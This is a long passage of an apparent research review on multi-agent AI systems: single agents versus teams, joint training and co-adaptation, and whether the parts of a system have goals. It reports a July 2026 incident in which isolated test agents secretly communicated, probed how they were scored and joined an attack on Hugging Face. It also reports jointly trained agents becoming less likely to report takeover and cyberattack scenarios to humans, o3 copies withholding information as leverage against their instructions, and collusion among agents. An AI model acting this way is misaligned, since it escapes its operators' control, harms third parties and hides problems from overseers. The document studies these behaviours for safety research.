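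The argument assumes that the reader makes perfect use of the context and that the messages contain nothing from outside C. The second assumption fails when a team's members fetch new documents. A single agent's own reasoning is also computed from C and so adds no information either, yet in Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent's accuracy rose from 29% to 42% when they let it think for longer. The theorem is about ideal readers, so it cannot settle which arrangement is better for a model that has to work out the answer.

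The tests covered four models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini) and two sets of questions that require chains of facts. Tran and Kiela set the same cap on thinking tokens for a single agent and for five kinds of team. These are the average accuracies at three of the six caps:

| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
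| Agents in sequence, each solving one step | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Separate subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a cap of 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned at all. The single agent had a clear lead at 1,000 tokens, but by 10,000 three of the teams had nearly caught up. The amount of reasoning also differed between systems with the same cap. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did alone, but the team still scored lower.

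The sequential team and the single agent got partly different questions right. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both ways, 124 only as a single agent and 72 only as a team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent did, which sometimes led it to the answer and sometimes away from the question. The same model can therefore behave quite differently depending on how software divides the work.

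Tran and Kiela also tested damaged contexts. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or with blanks, the sequential team did better than the single agent. The single agent still did better when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

#### Long contexts and handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, think much of the dispute comes from what each side holds fixed. The theorems that favour a single agent assume that it works as reliably with a long context as with a short one. Results that favour teams often come from comparisons in which the team uses more computation. Anchan and Sen's model includes both the harm from a growing context and the loss when one agent hands its work to another.

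In the model, a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is g = −log(1 − ε). The losses sum to G, and the chance of finishing the task is e^(−G). The loss per step grows with the amount of text in the context.

Their running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. With c tokens in the context, a step's loss is 0.002 + 0.000005c. Now suppose that a fresh copy takes over after every five transactions. It starts from the task statement and a 300-token summary, and each handoff costs an extra 0.02. The chances of a perfect ledger follow by calculation:

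| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh copy every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

On the short task, the handoff costs more than it saves. On the long ones, the single agent's growing context is the bigger problem.

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration, but they also ran a ledger test with one model. They measured how quickly its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much each handoff hurt performance. From these measurements, they predicted that fresh agents would start to do better at about 10 steps. Fresh agents did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The shortest test had 20 steps, so the tests did not confirm that the change happens at about 10.

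The fresh copies in this test barely differ from one agent that clears its memory and continues from its own notes. Many agent programs do this when their context gets too long, and Anchan and Sen point out that such methods have the same handoff overhead. The next copy receives the same summary whether the designer calls it another agent or the same agent after a reset, so for work done strictly in turn, the number of agents is largely a matter of description.

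Their model also covers several copies that attempt the same step. Copies of one model tend to fail together. In a simple version, a fraction ρ of cases gives every copy the same result, and in the rest the copies succeed or fail independently. If each copy fails with probability ε, the chance that all N copies fail is

ρε + (1 − ρ)ε^N

With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, one copy fails 30% of the time and three copies all fail 13.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. Because the copies share parameters, their errors are correlated, and adding more copies can never bring the rate at which all fail below ρε, which is 12% here. This limit holds even if a perfect judge picks out the right answer whenever any copy finds it.

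#### Tests with tools

Tran and Kiela's tests involved no tools. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require agents to act and react to the results. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave every arrangement the same tools and limit on total steps. The table compares the worst and best kinds of team with a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's average score.

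| Benchmark | Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On the finance task, the best team scored 63.1% and the single agent scored 34.9%. The task resembles the financial-report team's, since one agent can search regulatory filings while others search elsewhere. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team split the same job into looking up the recipe, checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and crafting. The first two agents contributed nothing, and their messages used up the team's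 allowance of steps.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Teams with a coordinator, which could check members' work, spread fewer errors than teams whose members worked alone.

The limit on steps did not make the amount of work equal. By Kim and colleagues' measure of overhead, a team with a coordinator was 285% above the single agent, so extra computation may explain part of the gain in finance. Their formula for predicting performance accounts for only about 37% of the variation in new cases, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they held back. They tested software repair and command-line work on only 20 tasks each.

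These results fit Anchan and Sen's account better than a general claim that teams are better or worse than single agents. Finance tasks involve separate searches that copies can run in parallel, whereas PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps with nothing worth delegating. In both, the team and the single agent had the same parameters, and only the arrangement changed the score.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

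The teams described so far were designed, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed without a designer. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant them to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

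Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They attribute the attack mainly to the agents' attempts to find out how the test was scored. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, though their coordination sometimes failed.

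The group was nearly homogeneous. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Much of the rest came from an unreleased internal model. All the agents had the same operator.

But describing the group as one agent would leave out most of what happened. Each agent had its own task and context, and read only some of the messages. Even at 100 tokens each, 70,000 messages would total seven million tokens, more than most models can read at once. The agents also worked at the same time, so the group could try many approaches within days. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

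That is a judgement after six days at OpenAI's offices, and nobody ran the single-agent comparison. Still, it supports the central claim of the patchwork hypothesis, that a group can have abilities its members lack. The hypothesis emphasises agents with different skills, but many of these agents had the same parameters. The group's gains came from numbers, shared findings and a division of labour. OpenAI had intended to test one isolated copy, which would not have measured those gains.

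### Several voices within one model

One model's reasoning can also resemble the work of several agents. In Li's experiments, a prompt had one model break a problem down, solve it and check the solution in separate parts of a single reply. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can do something similar without being asked.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often reads like a discussion. It contains many more questions and answers, changes of viewpoint, and resolved disagreements than the reasoning of ordinary chat models. This conversational style became more frequent when researchers trained models with rewards only for correct answers, which suggests that it helps with solving problems.

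Unlike the copies in a team, the voices share one context, so a sceptical voice has always read everything that the confident voice wrote. They also cannot work in parallel, because the model writes one token at a time. A society of thought is most like a homogeneous workflow in which every agent reads the whole history, except that the model, rather than software, chooses the next speaker as it writes.

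Asking one model to play several characters who work on a problem together does not reliably improve its answers. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes results for MultiPersona, a method that does this. With GPT-4o mini, MultiPersona scored exactly the same as ordinary step-by-step reasoning on five of the six benchmarks and 1.2 points lower on the sixth, HumanEval. The five exact ties may be a copying error, so this is weak evidence.

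The difference between a voice and an agent also matters to an operator. OpenAI could stop any one of the 1,200 agents while the others kept running, but it could not stop one voice in a model's reasoning without stopping the model.

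## What joint training changes

Most of the teams described so far ran on ordinary chat models with role instructions and had not been trained together. Joint training can change how a team's members treat one another, and it can produce a member that works well only with the partners it trained with.

Let J be a score for the whole system, such as its average reward on a set of tasks, and let parts A and B have parameters θ_A and θ_B. A developer trains them jointly if both updates aim to raise the same J:

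θ_A ← θ_A + η ∂J/∂θ_A

θ_B ← θ_B + η ∂J/∂θ_B

When A and B are trained separately, A's score does not depend on θ_B, and B's score does not depend on θ_A. The two parts may still be combined later in one product.

If B gives the final answer, A affects J only through the message it sends to B. Joint training is a matter of degree because methods differ in how much information about A's effect on J gets back to A through that message.

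### Grades of joint training

The differences can be seen in a small game, simplified from an example in Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A and B each see their own coin, which shows 0 or 1, but not the other's. A sends B one message, and B guesses whether the coins match. The team scores +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one.

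With no shared training, A learned something else, such as summarising text, and nothing in its training bore on whether its messages help B.

When the two parts share only a reward, both receive the team's +1 or −1, but each is trained to reduce its own loss. A might learn to predict the reward that follows each message it can send, treating B as part of its surroundings. While B still guesses at random, every message leads to +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so A learns that every message has an average reward of 0, and training doesn't push it towards a useful code.

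A developer can also estimate the gradient of J through sampled messages:

∂J/∂θ_A = average of R × ∂ log p(m)/∂θ_A

Here m is the message A happened to send, p(m) is the probability A gave it, and R is the team's reward. The update makes messages that preceded good results more likely. It works for words, which have no derivative, and its average is the true gradient of the shared score. A's update needs only A's own probabilities and R, so this grade is very close to a shared reward. In the coin game, the update also averages zero while B guesses at random.

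Finally, the developer can pass gradients directly through activations. The message is then a number that enters B's network, and the chain rule applies:

∂L/∂θ_A = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ_A

Suppose B predicts the reward for its guess as 0.1 × m × z, where m is A's message and z is +1 if the guess implies that A's coin shows 0 and −1 if it implies 1. Let L be half the squared error of that prediction. At m = 0, ∂L/∂m is −0.1 when A's coin shows 0 and +0.1 when it shows 1, whatever B guessed, so gradient descent raises m in the first case and lowers it in the second. A starts to signal what its coin shows even though the average reward is still zero.

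The parts of an ordinary network, including the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, learn from gradients passed back through the messages they send. A gradient gives a separate correction for every number in the message. A reward gives one number for everything the whole team did, so it is still necessary to work out how much each part contributed, a problem called credit assignment. If nine agents contribute equal and unrelated amounts of variation to a team's score, each agent's work explains only a ninth of that variation.

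### RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues compared two methods that differ mainly in whether gradients pass between agents. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), gradients stay inside each agent, and agents learn from the shared reward which messages are useful. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), agents exchange real numbers during training, and gradients flow back from the receiver to the sender. After training, DIAL's agents round each message to a single bit, so they run separately and communicate over the same narrow channel as RIAL's.

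One test was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can communicate only through a light switch, and must have someone announce when everyone has been there. With three agents, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. With four, DIAL with one set of parameters shared by all the agents did best, and RIAL with separate parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate.

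In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four usable bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 cases, enough for ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL learned nothing useful. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes that both methods were evaluated only on fully cooperative tasks with few agents.

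In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a small network called a projector translates the internal state of a non-language agent into vectors that a language model takes as input. Reinforcement learning trains the language model and the projector together while the non-language agent stays frozen. Gradients therefore update the translation between the two agents but not the non-language agent itself, which does not adapt to the language model.

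### Co-adaptation

Parts that learn together come to rely on each other's specific behavior, which researchers call co-adaptation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9.

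Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers and score 1 every time. A pair trained separately also scores 1, but probably with a different lever. If the pairs swap partners, the chance of a match is one in nine, so the average score falls to 0.11. Each agent plays perfectly with its original partner, but part of what it learned is an arbitrary agreement with that partner.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the interchangeable options for each partner during training. The agents can no longer agree on "lever 4", so they learn to pick the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. They score a tenth of a point less with their usual partner, but they can work with any unfamiliar partner trained by the same method.

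A similar fit develops between a model and its harness. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *JoMoHa* that training the two in turns made them progressively less compatible, and performance fell. Training them jointly gave the best success rates among the methods tested on three benchmarks, averaging 70.3%.

### The replacement test

To measure co-adaptation, a tester can swap one part for an equally skilled part trained elsewhere and see how much the system loses. For two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the score of a mixed pair as

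XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

where π and ρ are two separately trained pairs and the subscripts mark the seat each agent takes. The average self-play score (each pair with its own partner) minus the average cross-play score (mixed pairs) gives the loss.

Hu and colleagues ran this test on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited number of hints, so it helps if partners share private meanings for them. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, starting from an existing algorithm called SAD. Some versions had the extra training task of predicting whether a card is playable.

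| Training method | With own partner | With another agent trained by the same method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

All four methods look equally good until agents are paired with partners from other training runs. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the same hint to mean it should play the second card.

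The result also depends on where the replacement comes from. Hu and colleagues tested an existing self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random starting point. It averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, while the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with them. Testing with a replacement from a near-identical training run can therefore hide much of an agent's dependence on the partners it trained with.

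The number of players also matters. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a score of 23.98 for Other-Play agents in self-play and 17.36 when all three came from different runs. Wolski and colleagues, however, found that combining different implementations of Other-Play added no loss beyond that between training runs. Across 11 implementations in another cooperative game, Yokai, agents averaged 4.85 with partners from a different implementation and 4.89 with partners from another run of their own. The test first had to exclude implementations whose agents played poorly with their own partners, because otherwise a weak agent could be mistaken for an incompatible one.

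Agents that train together do not always co-adapt. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that agents trained without any special preparation coped with new teammates about as well as agents that had practised with rotating partners. This may be because these tasks involve fewer arbitrary choices than Hanabi does.

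When agents invent their own messages, replacing one of them can severely disrupt the team. *MetaMind* (2026) reports that, under one earlier method, the remaining agents' messages became uninterpretable and coordination collapsed after researchers replaced one member of a team in the video game StarCraft.

#### Language models as replacements

Language models that never trained as a team seem to do much better. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models, but the mixed teams had no drop like SAD's from 24 to 2.5. Both models learned from large amounts of human text, which probably led them to interpret hints in similar ways.

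*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) looked for habits that form during a conversation between two language models that had to describe things so that the partner could identify them. Human pairs gradually develop shorter descriptions that suit their own partner. The models' effort and vocabulary were statistically the same in real pairs and in artificial pairs with no shared history. Good teamwork between language models is therefore poor evidence that they have adapted to each other.

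### Teams of language models trained together

Developers have recently begun to train such teams with reinforcement learning. An early example is MAPoRL (2025), in which several models answer a question and then discuss it. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a verifier scores both the answers and the discussion, and all the models train on the shared reward. Further rounds of discussion improved the collaboration only because the models had trained together.

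Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger team in *Avalon-M1*. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, so they differ only in context. Training covered 147 kinds of task, and the time limit rose from two hours to just over five.

Credit assignment is simple. The team of agents tries each task 16 times, and the trainer compares each attempt's total reward with the group average. If an attempt did better than average, every token that any agent wrote in it becomes more likely, including those from a specialist whose work didn't help. The system combines two degrees of joint training. Gradients do not pass between agents, so joint training across them works through sampled messages. Within each agent, gradients pass directly through the activations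 of a mixture-of-experts model, though Zarov and colleagues froze its router.

Despite the crude signal, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. Zarov and colleagues also compared the trained team with a single agent and with the same agent given more computation in two different ways.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight agents without contact, best answer chosen | Team with up to eight hires |
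|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (research) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat one agent, letting that agent write as many tokens as the team closed about four fifths of the gap. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. This agrees with the earlier evidence that much of what a team of copies adds is extra parallel computation.

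Training changed how the copies organised themselves. In software projects, the share of hires who were lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%, and specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's. The share of runs that included a review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. The trainers had kept the organisation simple so that agents would learn how to use it, but they also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. Some of the growth in teamwork may reflect that penalty.

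One unwelcome change was that the agents became less likely to report the problem to humans in two of three test scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack. In all three, they almost always refused to take harmful actions throughout training. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because no reward encouraged outside reporting, though they did not isolate the cause. A safety test of how one agent responds to a harmful request could miss such a change.

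Zarov and colleagues also ran two models that had not trained in this set-up. Compared with a single agent in the same software, Avalon's eight-hire team gained 3.6 points on average. Nemotron 3 Super, which comes from the same base model, lost 2.7 points, and a larger model called Inkling Small lost 5.2. This is a weaker form of replacement test, because it replaces every member at once. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools. Putting one Nemotron agent into an otherwise unchanged Avalon team would come closer to measuring co-adaptation.

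#### Credit for individual agents

Giving everyone the same credit has costs. A team can succeed despite a misleading report or fail despite a useful one, and shared credit then teaches the wrong lesson. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, addressed this in teams that research questions online. A separate model labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, based on the evidence the subagent found and the known correct answer. If A is the team's advantage (how much better it did than the average attempt), the subagent receives:

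- max(A, 0) for a helpful report;
- A for a neutral one;
- min(A, 0) for a harmful one.

The main agent always receives the team's reward, A. If the team did badly and A = −1, a subagent with a helpful report receives 0 instead of a penalty. If A = +1, a subagent with a harmful report receives 0 instead of a reward. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this rule raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over shared credit and cut the longest chain of dependent steps by 24.5%. Wu and colleagues' method depends on a judge to label the reports as helpful or harmful, and it treats any label with confidence below 0.8 as neutral.

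According to Zarov and colleagues, the developer of Kimi K2.5 froze the subagents and trained only the agent that directs them, because credit was hard to assign among the agents and training was unstable. Wu and colleagues object that the subagents then can't learn to adapt to the director, and that using the updated model in both roles afterwards creates a mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the training as "frozen-then-joint", which suggests a later joint stage. The full algorithm is not public, so outsiders can't easily check which account is right.

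### Distilling a team into one model

A developer can also train a single "student" model on transcripts of a team solving many tasks, as on any other text. The student learns to produce the director's request, the searcher's report and the final answer in one context. If the team's members ran on different models, the student can learn to approximate each model's style, which gets around the obstacle that stopped one agent from imitating a mixed workflow exactly. The team's members become roles inside one model, so there is no longer a separate member to replace. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, cites *Chain-of-Agents* (2025) as an example that combines "multi-agent distillation" with reinforcement learning to build a single agent model.

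Distillation also has a credit assignment problem. If a successful transcript contains a misleading report that the director ignored, the student learns to write misleading reports too. Developers can filter the transcripts, but they need a way to judge each contribution, much as Wu and colleagues do.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* found that imitation improved a small model's play much less than reinforcement learning did, though it distilled players rather than whole teams. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on records of o3 and Grok 3 Mini playing Hanabi raised its score by about 21%, from roughly 4.8 to 5.8 out of 25. Reinforcement learning on ratings of o3's possible moves raised the small model's score by 7.5 points, to about 12.3.

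### How much the training history settles

Joint training explains why parts fit together, and it gives safety teams a reason to distrust tests of single parts. A SAD agent plays almost perfectly with the partner it trained with but very badly with an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a tester looking for dangerous abilities could wrongly clear an agent whose abilities appear only alongside its training partners.

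How a system was trained is a poor guide to whether it is one network or several agents. DIAL's agents were trained as if they were one network, yet after training each can run on its own machine and send single bits to the others. Avalon's chief executive can fire a specialist mid-task while the rest carry on. Conversely, FlexOlmo's experts were trained separately but run inside one model, and two Claude models from different releases can write successive halves of one reply.

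Training affects a running system only through the parameters it produces. Two systems with identical parameters would behave identically even if they were trained differently, so the dependence between parts matters more than how it arose. The replacement test measures that dependence directly, and its result is a matter of degree. Language models may pass the test because they were trained on similar data, and a copy of the same model would pass trivially, so the result needs careful interpretation.

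The test is also useful whenever a developer upgrades one member of a team. If the members trained together, replacing one with a better model can make the whole team perform worse, and a safety evaluation of the old team no longer applies.

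## Whether the parts have goals of their own

Two parts can rely on each other completely and still work against each other, as a buyer and a seller do. Joint training raises one score for the whole system, so no part can gain at another's expense. Parts with separate goals could, but it isn't obvious which parts of an AI system have goals at all.

### What it takes to have a goal

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, something is an agent if treating it as though it has beliefs and a goal helps to predict what it does. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win. This standard can count even a thermostat as an agent, though, since assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour quite well.

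*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter criterion that an experimenter can check. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

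Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts to choose left, so it passes the test.

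The experimenter can also separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, changes to the ice stop affecting its choice, because position was only a means to its goal, the cheese.

### Experts, small models and agents

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, the old thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this criterion the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does meet the criterion. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the finished policy is frozen and fails the criterion but the training process that produced it passes.

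An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer is like the thermostat. Suppose an engineer changed the layer so that it subtracted one expert's output instead of adding it. With its weights frozen, the expert would return the same vector as before. If training resumed, gradient descent would probably reverse the sign of the expert's output, but it would also adjust the other experts and layers to lower the same loss. The network adapts as a whole during training, so the expert has no goal that the rest of the network lacks.

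Suppose the acceptance test in a cascade begins to reject answers of more than 100 words. The small model sees only the question, so it keeps writing long answers. It would learn to write shorter ones if the developer trained it on which answers passed. Stating the new limit in its prompt would probably have the same effect at once, but the developer can't instruct an expert in a mixture-of-experts network this way.

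A language-model agent can often notice a change for itself and respond to it. If agent B in the financial-report team gets an error from its usual source of company filings, it can try another source without any retraining. Whether this passes the test depends on what "policy" means. If it means the fixed rule, set by the agent's parameters, that turns any context into probabilities for the next token, then no frozen language model ever adapts, because new information such as the error message changes only the context. The agent does adapt if "policy" means how it acts for the rest of the task.

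*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar objection. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm needs an extra variable for the mechanism, such as how slippery the ice is, behind each ordinary variable. A researcher can draw the same causal model with or without these extra variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. To distinguish modules from agents, it may be more useful to ask whether a part can respond to changed consequences without being retrained. Agents with tools usually can, but the experts in a mixture-of-experts network cannot.

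The algorithm also merges two agents into one when they share a goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot that both serve the person's preferences, which only the person knows. They treat the merger as a mistake and suggest that a later version might separate agents by what each one can remember. The current version would presumably count a financial-report team with a single assignment as one agent. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know what the team pursues, but it leaves out that agent C has read documents that agent D has not.

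### Team theory and game theory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study groups whose members share one payoff but have different information. The problem is to decide who should observe what, who should communicate with whom, and how each member should act on what it knows.

The coin game used earlier to compare grades of joint training is a team problem. The team averages 0 without a message and 1 with a one-bit message, so the channel is worth up to one point per round. A has no reason to lie about its coin, because a wrong guess lowers A's score as much as B's.

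Game theory covers the wider case in which each player has its own payoff. A message may then be a bluff, so the receiver has to consider what the sender gains from it. Agents form a team only if they rank every outcome identically, and wanting the same thing does not guarantee this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents that want the same prize have opposed interests if only one can win it.

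### The same parts under two scoring rules

Suppose agents B and C each have information the other could use, and each can share or withhold it. The table lists B's payoff first, then C's.

| | C shares | C withholds |
|---|---|---|
| B shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| B withholds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If C shares, B gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If C withholds, B gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Withholding is better for B either way, and the same is true for C. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both withhold and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had shared.

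If each agent instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, then when C shares, B gets 6 by sharing and 4 by withholding. When C withholds, B gets 4 by sharing and 2 by withholding. Sharing is now better whatever the other agent does. Only the scoring has changed, and the parameters, the contexts and the channel between the agents are the same as before.

A designer could also choose a rule in between, giving each agent its own payoff plus a fraction w of the other's. If C shares, B gets 3 + 3w by sharing and 4 by withholding. If C withholds, B gets 4w by sharing and 1 + w by withholding. In both cases, sharing is better once w exceeds one third. The agents' goals therefore become less separate gradually as w rises, but the best action changes abruptly. Each agent should withhold at w = 0.3 and share at w = 0.4.

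Copies of one model might reach the cooperative result without any change in scoring. Suppose C is a copy of B and makes the same choice as B with probability c. B's expected score is 3c if it shares and c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c if it withholds, so sharing looks better if c is above two thirds. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists defend this kind of reasoning between similar agents. Opponents reply that B's choice doesn't cause C's, and that withholding earns B one more point whatever C does.

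### Ten copies with one instruction

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the patchwork hypothesis, suggests that using copies of one base model may reduce misalignment within a group. An experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is enough.

In one experiment, ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. The agents could request and send pieces freely for 20 rounds. An agent neither lost nor gained anything by sending a piece, so the problem was easier than the prisoner's dilemma above. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. A simple program finished about 204 tasks by always requesting the pieces it needed, sending the pieces others requested and submitting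 completed tasks.

Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that ceiling, teams of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and teams of the more capable o3 reached 17%. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request automatically, but 15% when software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. About 39% of o3's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, including one that called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes contained such plans.

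Yadav and colleagues then paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The number of tasks o3 completed nearly tripled, to about half the ceiling. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, this is evidence of a goal, because o3's behaviour changed when the consequences of sharing changed for the sender. The goal evidently differed from the one in the instruction, which already made sharing worthwhile without the payment.

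The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when software made the requests. Unwillingness to share doesn't easily explain that fall, and the automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents. All eight models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, the o3 result shows that identical parameters and a shared instruction do not guarantee a common payoff in practice.

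### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** is a failure among agents that have the same goal. In the lever game described earlier, two agents from different training runs pull different levers although both would gain from matching. In a more practical example, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original model.

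They define **conflict** as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for one agent without being worse for any other. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual withholding is a conflict because both agents prefer mutual sharing. The outcome where one gets 4 and the other gets 0 is not, since any change would leave the winner worse off. The definition therefore covers waste but not exploitation. In GovSim, a test in which agents share resources such as a fishing lake, even groups of the most advanced language models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

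**Collusion** is cooperation that someone else has good reason to prevent. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

A common payoff rules out conflict by definition, because an outcome that is better for one agent is better for all. Agents can still miscoordinate by choosing incompatible ways to reach the same result. They can also collude. Hammond and colleagues extend the term "collusion" to agents whose interests fit together but who are "jointly misaligned" with what people want, and in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents with a single operator cooperated in something the operator never intended.

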